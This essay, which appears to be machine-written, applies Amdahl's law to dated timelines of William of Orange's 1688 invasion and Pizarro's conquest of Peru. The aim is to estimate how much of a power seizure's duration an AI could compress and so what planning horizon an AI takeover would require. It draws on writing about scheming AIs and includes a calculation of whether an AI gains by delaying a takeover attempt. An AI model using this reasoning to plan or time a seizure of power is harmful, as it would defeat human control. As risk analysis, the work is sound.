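# How much of the time taken by historical seizures of power came from human delay, and how much an AI could remove

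## How to divide the time a seizure of power takes

A seizure of power is the taking of control of a state or its government by force, threat or illegal means. Examples include military coups, armed conquests and the capture of a capital by a revolutionary party. Some seizures have taken hours, and others have taken decades, counting from when the organisers first decided to act. During that time, messengers travelled, conspirators sounded out colonels, committees argued and fleets waited in port for a wind. Some of the time was due to the organisers' own slowness and some to things they couldn't control, but historians seldom have a reason to separate the two.

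People who study the risks of artificial intelligence do have one. Some of them fear that an AI system, or a group of systems, could one day take control from humans, and they look to past conquests for hints about how that might go. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, does this openly, while granting that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI. How long such events took matters because of an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI has reason to seek a takeover, writes Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, only if its concern for consequences reaches far enough ahead for two things to happen: the plan has to succeed, and the AI then has to use the power for whatever it wanted. Call the reach of an agent's plans and concerns its planning horizon, H. If the seizure takes time T and putting the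 power to use takes time U, the condition is

H ≥ T + U.

An AI that must fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes six minutes. Ngo and colleagues make the same point about survival in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Survival helps a coffee-fetching machine only until the coffee arrives, while a broader goal gives it longer-lasting reasons to survive and gain resources.

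Nobody knows how large T would be for an AI, so the argument is incomplete. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls the horizon condition harder to evaluate than the others, because the horizon an AI needs depends on how fast it could get power and use it. He sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about an unlimited future, though he expects companies to want help with tasks such as growing a business over five years. Suppose a seizure of power took humans five years. An AI that cares only about the next year has no use for a five-year plan, but it may have a use for the same plan if most of that time was human delay and an AI could finish in four months. Historical durations would then be a poor guide to the horizon an AI needs.

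A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 post objected that developers will train AI systems to care about the law and common-sense ethics, and that at least some of those concerns have no end date. Carlsmith's later essay similarly allows that an AI might understand "harmlessness" to include harm in the distant future, even if its designers never meant that. Such a system meets the horizon condition however slow the seizure is, so T matters less. T matters most for systems whose concerns extend over months or a few years.

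A long horizon alone does not make takeover attractive. The usual argument is that power, like money, helps with many goals. Carlsmith examined this argument at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that philosophers have many ways of resisting it, and Carlsmith now thinks that some of his earlier work left the idea too vague. He also wants to know how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI would mind failing, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its peaceful options are. History offers some evidence on several of these points, but for T it provides dates.

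### When the clock starts and stops

Timing for each of the six cases, which range from Pizarro's conquest of Peru to South Korea's failed martial law of 2024, starts at the first documented decision to take power. It ends at settled control, the point after which no rival can realistically reverse the seizure. For a failed attempt, it ends when the attempt collapses.

Political scientists who count coups use simpler rules. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, treat a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but still use it in their updated data. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, require a month. Under either rule, the Soviet coup of 1991 failed, because its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. But a new government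 can survive a month with a hostile army still in the field, and its seizure of power is then clearly unfinished. Settled control accounts for such cases, but identifying it takes judgement, and two careful historians may date it months apart.

The start date makes a bigger difference. Marshall and Marshall record the day on which a coup begins, which leaves out the preparation. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because large news outlets often miss them and governments have an incentive to invent them to justify repression. When they checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier datasets, they found 167, mainly plots and rumours, in which nobody had openly challenged the leader's authority. This is sensible for a dataset, but it removes the months in which organisers recruit, argue and gather supplies, which matter for the present question.

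So the start date has to come from letters, memoirs, trial records and official inquiries. These tend to put the start too late, because people usually discuss a plan before anyone writes it down. The first documented decision is only the latest possible start, and the seizure may have taken longer than measured, by an amount nobody can determine.

Six cases cannot give a reliable average either. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that history offers few independent cases and that people disagree about which events to include, such as France's quasi-legal change of regime in 1958. A dated timeline can still show what the organisers were waiting for in a given month, which an average would hide.

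### Seven kinds of delay

Organiser's delay is time lost because the people seizing power were slow to communicate, recruit, decide or move. External wait is time they spent waiting for something they did not control. Seven narrower categories fall under these two.

| Kind of delay | Where the time goes | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Message delay | News or orders travel | Organiser's delay |
| Recruiting delay | Organisers find, test and win over the people they need | Organiser's delay |
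| Deliberation delay | Organisers argue and decide | Organiser's delay |
| Transport and building time | People make, gather and move ships, weapons, supplies and troops | Organiser's delay, with a physical minimum |
| Opponent wait | An opponent has yet to leave, move, weaken or make a mistake | External wait |
| Weather wait | Season, wind or cloud prevents action | External wait |
| Acceptance wait | Officials, elites or the public have yet to treat the new rulers as the government | External wait |

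Recruiting delay and acceptance wait can be hard to separate because both involve persuading people. Recruiting delay concerns the people the organisers need in order to act, such as the officer who commands the tanks, while acceptance wait concerns everyone whose obedience they need in order to govern once they have seized government buildings. The same person can appear under both headings, first as a conspirator and later as a minister whose colleagues are still undecided.

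Transport and building time includes both avoidable delay and necessary physical work. If a fleet takes ten weeks, six may go on confusion over contracts and four on loading and sailing. Better organisation can shorten the six weeks. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) made a similar division in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, which models a three-year research project with twelve months of laboratory work. They assumed that machines could speed up nine of those months but not the other three, because cells and animals grow at their own pace.

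Their paper also uses peer review as an example of waiting for acceptance. Peer review of a scientific article took 17 weeks in one study they cite, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Even if the article's author typed a hundred times faster, it would hardly be accepted any sooner.

### Three tests for classing a delay

A timeline gives dates and gaps between dates. To class a gap, three questions help.

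1. What were the organisers waiting for? The answer should be a thing or an event, such as a reply from abroad, a vote in committee or the departure of a garrison. "The right moment" will not do until someone can say what would have made it right.
2. Who controlled it? If the organisers could have brought it about sooner by working faster or better, the gap is organiser's delay. If it depended on an enemy, on the season or on the public, it is external wait.
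3. Would a faster organiser have acted sooner? Imagine the same people with instant messages and instant decisions, and leave everything else as it was. If they would still have been standing there on the same date, their slowness did not cause the gap.

The third question is needed to correct the answers to the other two. A committee may spend three weeks arguing during a month when nobody could have sailed. The organisers controlled the argument, but ending it early would not have let them sail any sooner. How quickly a force moves once an obstacle is gone helps show whether the obstacle was the only thing delaying it. A force that moves within a day of the weather clearing was probably ready and waiting. If it takes another fortnight, it was not fully ready when the weather cleared.

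Builders and their lawyers have long argued over this problem, because somebody has to pay when a building is late. The Society of Construction Law's *SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017) sorts delays by whether the client or the contractor carried the risk. Under the common forms of contract, bad weather gives the contractor more time but no more money. The Protocol also describes a "but-for" analysis, which removes a delay from the record of what happened and works out when the job would have ended without it. The third test is a rough version of this analysis. For a finished project, the Society considers it more reliable to start from the lost time and search for every possible cause than to start from a suspected cause and look for its effects. This advice suits history well, because it is easy to blame a slow month on a famous quarrel among conspirators that may not have caused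 it.

The parallel has limits. Unlike builders, conspirators have no contract that sets out in advance who carries which risk. The Society warns that delay analysis is rarely exact to within a few days, even on building sites with logs and schedules. For a sixteenth-century conquest, a margin of weeks is more realistic. The third test concerns something that never happened, so its answer is always an inference, and organisers who write memoirs have every reason to present indecision as patience.

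### What a speed-up would save

Once each gap has a class, arithmetic can give a first estimate of how long the same seizure would take a faster organiser. Suppose the steps follow one another, each starting when the one before it ends. Let dᵢ be the duration of step i and sᵢ the factor by which the new organiser speeds it up. The new total is

T′ = Σ dᵢ/sᵢ.

An external wait has s = 1, because the organiser's speed makes no difference to it. If 200 days of organiser's delay are followed by 100 days of external wait, speeding up the organiser's part 100 times cuts the total from 300 days to 200/100 + 100/1 = 102 days, which is slightly less than three times as fast. With infinite speed, the total would be 100 days, exactly three times as fast.

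Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If a fraction f of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the overall speedup is 1/((1 − f) + f/s), which can never exceed 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to hardware design: an AI that does a fifth of the work 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235, with a ceiling of 1.25. Hebenstreit and colleagues get a larger speedup because more of their imagined project can be compressed. Its 36 months fall to 3.6 if AI does the thinking 100 times faster and the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster. The three months of biology do not shrink, so their share of the project rises from 8% to 83%. Both examples use assumed speeds. When Hebenstreit's team asked eight senior researchers about theirs, seven thought the figure for carrying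 out experiments was too high.

The same thing happens to the 300-day seizure. Raising the speed-up from 100 to 1,000 cuts the total only from 102 days to 100.2. But suppose the speed-up stays at 100 and a historian has misclassified 20 of the 200 days, which were really spent waiting for an opponent. The total becomes 180/100 + 120 = 121.8 days, about a fifth longer. Beyond a certain point, the AI's speed matters much less than how the days were spent, such as whether three weeks were lost to a quarrel or a blocked harbour.

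The sum is correct only if the steps don't overlap, and they often do. Project planners handle this by finding the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the total duration. Shortening a step outside that chain saves no time. Suppose that organisers need 200 days to recruit their people and, from the same starting day, must also wait 180 days for the sailing season. Recruiting is the critical path, so they can act on day 200. If recruiting took no time, they would still have to wait until day 180 for the season, and would save 20 days. Subtracting all 200 days of recruiting from the timeline would overstate the saving tenfold.

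In this example, removing only the wait for the season saves nothing, because recruiting lasts until day 200 anyway. Removing only the recruiting time saves 20 days, but removing both saves all 200, because the two run in parallel. Each delay's share of the total can therefore change when another delay changes. When several chains of steps overlap, the formula applies to each chain separately, and the longest result is the new total. Speeding up one step can make a previously unnoticed wait determine the date.

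Construction lawyers face a similar problem when two delays overlap. In the Society of Construction Law's example, a contractor's failings push completion from 21 January to 25 February. Meanwhile, the client orders a change that would by itself have pushed completion to 14 February. The Society recommends treating the contractor as the sole cause, because the building would have been late even without the client's change, though it concedes that older appeal cases may support the other view. This recommendation helps decide who pays for the delay, but it doesn't measure how much time a perfect contractor would have saved. The client's change would still have delayed completion to 14 February, so removing the contractor's five-week delay would have saved only eleven days.

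### When waiting helps

Delay is often harmless, although the analysis so far has counted every day of it as a loss. Steps off the critical path can run slowly without delaying the whole project. Builders do this deliberately and call it pacing. If the steel is late, for example, they gain little by rushing the windows. Conspirators who must wait for spring anyway can spend the winter testing their recruits more carefully. Their recruiting will look slow in a timeline, but recruiting faster might have left them with a worse conspiracy on the same date.

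Sometimes a seizure of power is slow because going slowly helps it succeed. According to *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a leader who already holds office can take control in steps so ambiguous that most people find it safer to go along, and the outcome may be settled before any decisive act. If the leader took all those steps in one afternoon, much of the ambiguity would disappear.

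An organiser may also hold back because the odds are improving. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that an AI that acts early may fail for lack of resources, while one that waits gives its developers time to change its goals or replace it with a newer model. In a simplified calculation, let p be the chance of success today, q the chance of success tomorrow and h the chance of losing the opportunity overnight. Waiting a day is better if (1 − h) × q is greater than p. If p is 50% and q is 51%, waiting is better at an overnight risk of 1%, since 0.99 × 0.51 is about 0.505. At a risk of 3%, the product is about 0.495, so acting now is better. The calculation leaves out how bad failure would be and how good it would be never to try. Both belong in a full account of whether an AI would choose confrontation, the subject of *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic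 Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026).

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a model in training at a second-tier laboratory that expects a general AI uprising in a few years and behaves well until then so that it can survive and take part. Its own steps might take only days, but its horizon has to cover years because the uprising is outside its control. By the three tests, those years are external wait, and a faster model would not shorten them. T′ therefore gives the shortest horizon that could make a particular plan worthwhile, and an organiser who does better by waiting needs a longer one.

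## William of Orange takes the English crown, 1688–1689

In November 1688 William, Prince of Orange, landed in south-west England with a Dutch army. King James II, a Catholic who ruled a mostly Protestant country, fled within weeks, and William accepted the crown a hundred days after landing. William was James's nephew and was married to his elder daughter, Mary. He led the Dutch army and held the office of stadtholder, the leading post in the main Dutch provinces. He expected another war with Louis XIV of France and wanted England's money and ships on the Dutch side. His takeover involved almost every kind of delay, often two at a time.

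### Dates and calendars

England still used the Julian calendar (Old Style), which ran ten days behind the Gregorian calendar (New Style) of Holland and France. Single dates below are Old Style, and where two appear, as in 5/15 November, Old Style comes first. Years begin on 1 January, although English clerks of the time changed the year in March and so dated papers of February 1689 to 1688. The original documents also contain errors. The Commons clerk, whose journal appears in British History Online's *Prince of Orange's declaration*, dated William's arrival in London to "Tuesday the Seventeenth of December", but that Tuesday was the 18th.

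| Old Style | New Style | Event | What William needed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 1688 | About 10 May | William asks for a formal invitation | English supporters, ships, troops, money |
| 30 June | 10 July | Seven Englishmen send the invitation | Ships, troops, money, Dutch consent |
| 12 September | 22 September | Loading of the fleet begins | Dutch consent, safety from France |
| 17 September | 27 September | French army besieges Philippsburg | Dutch consent, the rest of the loading |
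| 28 September | 8 October | Loading ends; Holland openly approves | An east wind |
| 14 October | 24 October | The wind turns east | Final boarding |
| 19 October | 29 October | First sailing | A safe crossing |
| 21 October | 31 October | A storm forces William back to port | An east wind, new horses |
| 1 November | 11 November | Second sailing | A safe crossing |
| 5 November | 15 November | Landing at Torbay, in Devon | The collapse of James's army |
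| 18 December | 28 December | William enters London | James's departure |
| 23 December | 2 January 1689 | James leaves for France | A request to govern |
| 28 December | 7 January | William takes over the government | Elections |
| 22 January 1689 | 1 February | The Convention meets | Agreement on the throne |
| 13 February | 23 February | William and Mary accept the crown | |

### Soundings and the invitation

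Dutch envoys had been cultivating James's opponents since 1687, so the starting date is debatable. The first documented decision comes from a conversation recorded by Gilbert Burnet, a clergyman in William's circle. At the end of April 1688 William met Edward Russell, an unofficial envoy of the opposition, asked for a formal invitation and gave the end of September as the likely date. William later claimed that Russell had forced the decision by warning that the English would rise with or without Dutch help. Historians dispute this version, but no earlier date is better documented, so the count starts on 30 April.

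The invitation took another two months. On 10 June the queen gave birth to a son, so the country now faced the prospect of a Catholic dynasty rather than one Catholic king. William's cousin Zuylestein travelled to England that month, ostensibly to congratulate the parents, and coordinated with the opposition. On 30 June seven men, among them Russell, the Earl of Danby and the Bishop of London, sent William the invitation. In the extract The National Archives reproduces, they told him that "nineteen parts of twenty" of the people wanted a change. They also feared delay because they expected to be less able to defend themselves each day.

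William was already preparing during the apparent recruiting delay of 61 days. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he had begun to build up his army in the first half of 1688 without consulting the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces. Two of his confidants, Hans Willem Bentinck and Everard van Weede van Dijkveld, spent months travelling around Europe in secret to arrange troops and loans. If the landing had to wait for the army, a faster invitation would not have made it happen sooner.

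How to classify the 61 days depends on how historians view the whole event. Israel (1992) argues in *History in the making* that the revolution was really a Dutch invasion. On that reading, the letter was mainly useful as propaganda, and the 61 days count as transport and building time. The signatories had little political power of their own, which supports this view, although together they looked like a broad cross-section of the country. On the older English reading, William could not have gone without them, so the 61 days count as recruiting delay. In practice, the officers he recruited mattered more than the signatories. John Churchill, one of James's senior commanders, promised his support in August, which helped convince William that the risk was acceptable.

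### The fleet and the siege of Philippsburg

William assembled 260 transport ships and about 15,000 soldiers, far more than his English friends thought necessary. The soldiers made up nearly half of the Dutch army, which alarmed the States General. A French invasion had almost overrun the republic in 1672, and William now proposed to take these troops overseas just as another war was coming. Bentinck hired 13,616 German soldiers to hold the border fortresses, but most had still not arrived in September.

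Louis XIV greatly reduced the danger of a French attack on the Dutch that autumn by sending an army to Germany. On 6 September, New Style, the Ottomans had lost Belgrade to the forces of Emperor Leopold, who could now move troops to Germany, and Louis wanted to strike there first. On 17/27 September a French army of 30,000 to 40,000 men began to besiege Philippsburg, a fortress on the Rhine some 400 kilometres from The Hague, and stayed there for more than a month. William could therefore bring soldiers from the eastern border to the coast before all their German replacements had arrived.

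Other French actions besides the siege also changed Dutch minds. On 12/22 September the French seized over a hundred Dutch ships, many owned by Amsterdam merchants. Four days later, one day before the siege began, Amsterdam's city council agreed to back William. Amsterdam dominated the States of Holland, the assembly of the richest province, which paid nearly 60% of the republic's budget. Louis's envoy had also given the Dutch a letter on 30 August/9 September threatening them with destruction if they interfered in Germany. Louis meant to intimidate them, but the letter also confirmed where his army was going.

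William put his case to the States of Holland in a secret session on 19/29 September, and to deputies of the States General on 28 September/8 October. *The English Crisis, Emperor Leopold, and the Origins of the Dutch Intervention* (Kampmann 2012) reconstructs the argument from these speeches and from Bentinck's talks with Brandenburg. The argument was that England was heading for a clash between king and people, and either outcome would hurt the Dutch. If James won, England would side with France, and if his opponents won without William, they would set up a republic. The Dutch remembered the last English republic as a ruthless trade rival.

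In July, Emperor Leopold's government in Vienna had also told William that Louis was offering to give up Alsace, among other things, if Leopold stayed neutral. Kampmann thinks the offers were almost certainly fictitious, but William believed in them and used them to win support. Kampmann also doubts the view of another historian, Steven Pincus, that William was striking first against an imminent English attack. William's diplomats had insisted all year that England was too divided to attack anyone. Both readings give William a reason not to wait until 1689. On Pincus's reading, James might attack, and on Kampmann's, the English crisis might end without William.

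William needed the consent of the Dutch assemblies to act, so obtaining it counts as recruiting. The consent and the money both came quickly once France had committed itself. Amsterdam's financial market raised a loan of four million guilders in three days, and the banker Francisco Lopes Suasso provided another two million.

William spent the summer both preparing a fleet and waiting for Louis to act. Loading began five days before the siege and finished eleven days after the siege began, so preparing the fleet held William up eleven days longer than waiting for Louis did. Even if the ships, men and stores had been ready in May, William would still have faced an assembly afraid to let the army go.

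Louis's move mattered so much partly because the German replacement troops were late. If Bentinck had filled the fortresses by July, the Dutch might have worried less about where the French army was. If William had acted much faster, he could then have shortened part of the wait for Louis to move too, though hired garrisons would not have calmed merchants who feared a war with France.

Speed also helped because Louis assumed the Dutch could not prepare such an expedition before the season closed, so he held back his threats until early September. Weapons and Warfare recounts that the pace of the preparations astonished diplomats at The Hague and in the rest of Europe.

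### The "Protestant wind"

The fleet was ready on 28 September/8 October, early enough in most years to sail before the autumn storms. In 1688 the storms came early, and south-westerly gales held the ships in the port of Hellevoetsluis. Catholics in the Netherlands and Britain prayed for the "popish wind" to continue, while Londoners prayed for it to change. The diarist John Evelyn, whom Historia quotes, described people praying "incessantly" for a wind that would bring them a Protestant ruler.

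The wind turned east on 14/24 October. William boarded two days later and sailed three days after that. The sixteen days before the wind changed were clearly spent waiting for the weather. The next five are less clear, since a force that was completely ready should have left sooner. But more than 400 vessels carrying some 40,000 soldiers, sailors and others needed more than an afternoon to leave port, and the Dutch still had paperwork to finish. The States General did not resolve to explain the expedition to foreign courts until 18/28 October. The resolution, which appears in Distant Reader's *A Collection of Papers Relating to the Present Juncture of Affairs*, contains an assurance that William did not intend to remove James from the throne.

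A gale scattered the fleet almost at once and forced William back on 21/31 October. He lost one ship and nearly a thousand horses. Dutch newspapers deliberately exaggerated the damage and suggested that the expedition might wait until spring. William replaced his losses and refused to go ashore. He sailed again on 1/11 November, as soon as the wind changed, so the repairs probably did not delay him. The fleet was within sight of the English coast within two days (Gabbard 2000).

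The east wind that carried William down the Channel also kept the English fleet, under Lord Dartmouth, in the Thames estuary. This coincidence made the "Protestant wind" famous, and many people took it for an act of God. Powley (1928), drawing largely on Dartmouth's papers, blames the navy's failure on bad strategic choices as well as the weather. James had kept his ships on the defensive because he expected the Dutch to fight for control of the sea before they risked a landing. William had planned to fight first, but storms made conditions on the transports so bad that he decided to avoid battle.

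Even with a favourable wind, the English fleet might not have stopped William. It was outnumbered and short of men and supplies, and some of its captains sympathised with him. After the storm Dartmouth considered blockading Hellevoetsluis but decided against it, partly because of the weather and partly because he could not rely on his crews. The wind's part in the navy's failure is probably overstated, but the wind alone kept William in port, and no amount of organisation could have moved a sailing fleet against it.

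News travelled slowly too. On 3/13 November a correspondent at Deal, on the Kent coast, reported that an English warship had captured a Dutch transport with four companies of infantry aboard. The report appeared in a Haarlem newspaper a week later, on 10/20 November, when William was already in Exeter (Moerwijk 2020, *Berichtgeving Glorious Revolution*). Such delays affected everybody in 1688, but William usually waited longer for other things than he did for news.

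### From the landing to the king's flight

William landed at Torbay on 5 November, entered Exeter on the 9th and stayed there for twelve days. He had the better soldiers, but he and his English supporters wanted to avoid bloodshed, and Torbay was far enough from London to give James's government time to fall apart. The delay was an opponent wait that William chose, because he could have marched sooner but would probably have had to fight.

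James did not use the time well. On 17 November a group of bishops and lords asked him to call a free Parliament. He promised to call one once William had left the country. Two days later he joined his main force of 19,000 men at Salisbury, where morale was low and officers had begun to desert. William advanced on the 21st. On the 23rd James agreed to retreat, and on the 24th Churchill went over to William, along with the Duke of Grafton and Prince George of Denmark, husband of James's younger daughter Anne.

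The desertions were few but very damaging. In a letter explaining his desertion to James, also in Distant Reader's collection, Churchill wrote that he could never expect to do as well under another government and blamed his conscience. He did not mention that he had promised William his support in August. William had recruited Churchill three months before he needed him, and doing so faster would have changed nothing, because Churchill deserted only once William's army was in the field.

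On 8 December James's envoys met William at Hungerford to hear his terms. Many people thought them a reasonable basis for a settlement, but James was convinced his life was in danger. He sent his wife and son to France and followed on 10 December. On the way he dropped the Great Seal into the Thames, hoping to prevent anyone from summoning a Parliament. The next day fishermen caught him at Faversham, in Kent.

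James's capture was awkward for William because James was still king, and he returned to London on 16 December to cheering crowds. William had him escorted to Rochester, from which he could easily reach France, and entered London himself on the 18th. The guards at Rochester had instructions not to prevent an escape, and James left on 23 December. If the fishermen had not captured James, William might have reached the next stage a few days earlier.

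William's army spent part of the 43 days between Torbay and London marching. It took four days to reach Exeter, about 270 kilometres from London. At an assumed 15 to 20 kilometres a day, the rest of the march would take 14 to 18 days. Transport therefore accounts for 18 to 22 of the 43 days, which leaves 21 to 25 for the collapse of James's government. Including the five more days before James left the country, the wait for the opponent after the landing was 26 to 30 days.

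### The Convention

By 18 December William controlled the capital and, in practice, the army, the navy and the public money. It took him another 57 days to become king. He had no legal authority in England, and he had promised in his published declaration to leave the succession to a free Parliament. Only a king could lawfully summon one, so the king's departure left nobody able to do it.

William improvised by inviting everyone who had sat in the Commons under Charles II, James's predecessor, to meet him on 26 December with the leaders of the City of London. They asked him to run the government and to call a Convention, which was a Parliament in all but name. The lords had already made a similar request, on 25 December according to Archontology's *England*. Grey's *Debates in 1689* records that William received the Commons' address on the 27th and accepted the next day.

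The summons went out on 29 December for a meeting on 22 January, 24 days later. Local officers had to give at least ten days' notice of each election and hold it within ten days of receiving their letters, which left them little choice of date. The other fourteen days were spent carrying letters to every county and bringing the members to Westminster. Faster communication could have shortened those fourteen days but not the notice period, which existed so that people would accept the result.

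The Convention then had to decide how the throne could be vacant while James was alive. On 28 January the Commons resolved that James had broken the "original contract" between king and people and had abdicated by leaving, and that the throne was vacant. Many lords disliked this, and some wanted a regent to govern in James's name. They lost the vote on 29 January by 51 to 48, according to the early printed account that Linguistic DNA reproduces, or by 51 to 49, according to History Moments (2011). On either count, two peers changing sides would have reversed the result.

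On 2 February, according to the debate record on Distant Reader, the Lords returned the Commons' resolution with amendments that replaced "abdicated" with "deserted" and removed the claim that the throne was vacant. The wording mattered because a throne that had never been vacant would have passed automatically to the next heir. For those who rejected James's infant son, that heir was Mary, and William would have been only the queen's husband.

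William was losing patience, as Ireland was slipping out of control and the French were overrunning the Rhineland. On 3 February he told Danby and another leading peer, the Marquess of Halifax, that he would go home unless the Convention made him joint monarch. Mary had already made clear that she would not reign without him. The Lords gave way three days later, and British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 14* records their vote to declare the couple king and queen and the names of peers who dissented. The Convention spent the last week on oaths and the Declaration of Right, which listed James's abuses and the subjects' rights. William and Mary accepted the crown on 13 February.

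The time the Convention spent debating belongs under acceptance wait rather than deliberation delay, because most of its members had not organised the seizure and William needed their agreement to rule. A few people were both organisers and people whose agreement he needed. Danby had signed the invitation in June, and Henry Sidney, who wrote it, sat on the committee that drafted the Commons' request in December.

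William might have saved a week or more by issuing his ultimatum when the Convention met on 22 January, since it worked in three days when he issued it on 3 February. But by then the lords had already tried and failed to agree on a regency. An ultimatum on 22 January would also have confirmed the suspicion, which William had publicly denied, that he had come for the crown.

### Counting the days

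The count here is 289 days, ending on 13 February 1689, when England had a new king and a settlement that its main institutions had accepted. Other end dates are reasonable. Someone interested only in physical control of England could stop at James's departure on 23 December 1688, after 237 days. But fighting continued elsewhere. Scotland did not offer William and Mary its crown until the spring of 1689, and a rising there in James's favour lasted into 1690, with some resistance in the Highlands until early 1692. James landed in Ireland with French support in March 1689. In the summer of 1690 a French naval victory off Beachy Head gave Louis brief control of the Channel, and James urged him to invade England at once. Someone who thinks James still had a realistic chance in 1690 should count more than two years, and up to three and a half if they include the whole Irish war, which ended in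 October 1691.

The largest uncertainty is what to attribute the 151 days from 30 April to 28 September to, since the preparations and the wait for France overlapped. The middle column of the table attributes this period to the preparations, which finished last. The right-hand column attributes everything up to the siege of Philippsburg to the French, because the Dutch might not have released the army any sooner. The smaller ranges reflect uncertainty about whether the invitation was essential, how long the march needed to take, what happened in the five days before the first sailing, and how much of the election period was travel.

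| Kind of delay | Days, if the preparations set the date | Days, if the French move set the date |
|---|---|---|
| Message delay (including members' travel) | 0–14 | 0–14 |
| Recruiting delay | 0–61 | 0–11 |
| Deliberation delay | About 0 | About 0 |
| Transport and building time | 112–182 | 22–42 |
| Opponent wait | 26–30 | 166–170 |
| Weather wait | 29–34 | 29–34 |
| Acceptance wait | 38–52 | 38–52 |
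| **All organiser's delay** | **173–196** | **33–56** |
| **All external wait** | **93–116** | **233–256** |

Deliberation added almost no delay because William's circle debated questions such as whether to seek a naval battle while something else was already holding up the expedition.

In the middle column, organiser's delay took 60% to 68% of the time. Removing all of it would leave 93 to 116 days, but only if the Dutch would have let the army go before the siege of Philippsburg began on day 140. If they would not, William would have needed 233 to 256 days even without any organiser's delay. Leaving on day 140 itself, before the gales set in, might have shortened this somewhat, to 204 to 222 days if there was no wait for weather.

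## Pizarro's conquest of Peru, 1529–1533

Francisco Pizarro, a Spanish soldier and landowner in Panama, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in about half an hour on 16 November 1532. The Spanish Crown had licensed the conquest more than three years earlier, and Pizarro needed another year to enter the Inca capital, Cuzco. Distance slowed almost everything he did, because he was an ocean away from his king and a long voyage from his nearest supplies, whereas William of Orange had only a narrow sea to cross.

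Most of the dates come from men who took part in the conquest. *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* contains accounts by Astete, Francisco de Xeres and others. Xeres was Pizarro's secretary and wrote on the spot. Precise dates for the expedition begin only in May 1532. Where only the month is known, the table uses the 15th.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation in Spain | 26 July 1529 – January 1530 | About 173 | Finding men and ships |
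| Atlantic crossing and Panama | January 1530 – January 1531 | About 365 | Travel, recruiting, local obstruction |
| Northern coast | January 1531 – 16 May 1532 | About 487 | Reinforcements, fighting, rain |
| Base at San Miguel | 16 May – 24 September 1532 | 131 | Fetching men and stores, founding a town |
| March to Cajamarca | 24 September – 15 November 1532 | 52 | Marching, scouting, rest |
| Capture of Atahualpa | 15–16 November 1532 | 1 | Waiting for Atahualpa to come |
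| Ransom | 16 November 1532 – 26 July 1533 | 252 | Collecting treasure, awaiting more Spaniards |
| March to Cuzco | 26 July – 15 November 1533 | 112 | Travel and fighting |
| **Total** | | **1,573** | |

### A licence from across the ocean

Pizarro had first sailed south from Panama on 14 November 1524. He and his partner, Diego de Almagro, spent years exploring a swampy coast, and 130 of the roughly 180 men in their first two parties died. The governor of Panama eventually let the men come home if they wanted to. Pizarro carried on with sixteen men by Xeres's count, or thirteen by most others, and found rich Inca towns before his permission to explore ran out.

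The count starts with the first dated document, the licence that the Crown issued at Toledo on 26 July 1529. The captains had talked earlier of raising enough men to conquer the land, but nobody recorded the date. Pizarro had left for Spain in 1528 because the governor would not support another voyage. Counting from his departure would add between seven and nineteen months.

The Crown's consent counts as recruiting delay, like the consent of the Dutch assemblies in William's case. With instant messages, Pizarro could have bargained with the Crown from Panama. He could hardly have gone without permission, since one governor had already taken most of his men away. Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico between 1519 and 1521, did go without permission and, as Kokotajlo recounts, then had to interrupt his campaign to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

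The licence gave Pizarro six months to leave Spain. He slipped out of the port of San Lúcar in January 1530 because, according to Prescott's *History Of The Conquest Of Peru*, he feared that the enterprise would be stopped if the facts came out. He sailed from Panama a year later. If the Atlantic crossing took about two months, he spent the other ten recruiting and dealing with people in Panama who tried to stop him. The licence had also made Pizarro governor for life and given his partner Almagro little more than a fortress. This strained the partnership, which depended on Almagro for reinforcements.

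### Sixteen months on the coast

Pizarro left Panama with 180 men and 37 horses and reached the bay of San Mateo, in what is now Ecuador, in thirteen days. The same journey had taken more than two years on the earlier voyages. It was shorter this time because the pilots knew the route; the ships were not much faster.

Then the expedition slowed down. At the town of Coaque, Pizarro seized gold and sent his ships to Panama and Nicaragua for more men and horses. Two came back with 26 horsemen and 30 foot soldiers. He moved on to the island of Puná, where he waited for the rains to end and fought the islanders. Two more ships joined him there under Hernando de Soto.

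Pizarro was probably waiting for more than the rains to end. Sick men were recovering and reinforcements were still arriving during the same months. The rainy season on that coast lasts about four months, so weather explains at most 120 of the 487 days, and perhaps none of them.

In May 1532 Pizarro moved south from Tumbez, on the mainland, and founded the town of San Miguel as a base. Bringing up the men and stores he had left at Tumbez took thirty days. He then turned inland with 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers. He had fewer men than he had brought from Panama, partly because he left a garrison, but many more horses, which mattered a great deal at Cajamarca.

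Pizarro stood still for about 28 of the 52 days of his march inland. He spent ten days preparing his force, eight waiting for de Soto to scout a nearby town, and ten resting at various stops. Without these halts he might have reached Cajamarca around 18 October, but Atahualpa was not yet there. In early November local people still placed Atahualpa at Huamachuco, which Pizarro's brother Hernando later reached on the third day of a march from Cajamarca. Moving faster would have saved Pizarro some time, but he would have had to wait for Atahualpa or look for him elsewhere.

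### The capture and the ransom

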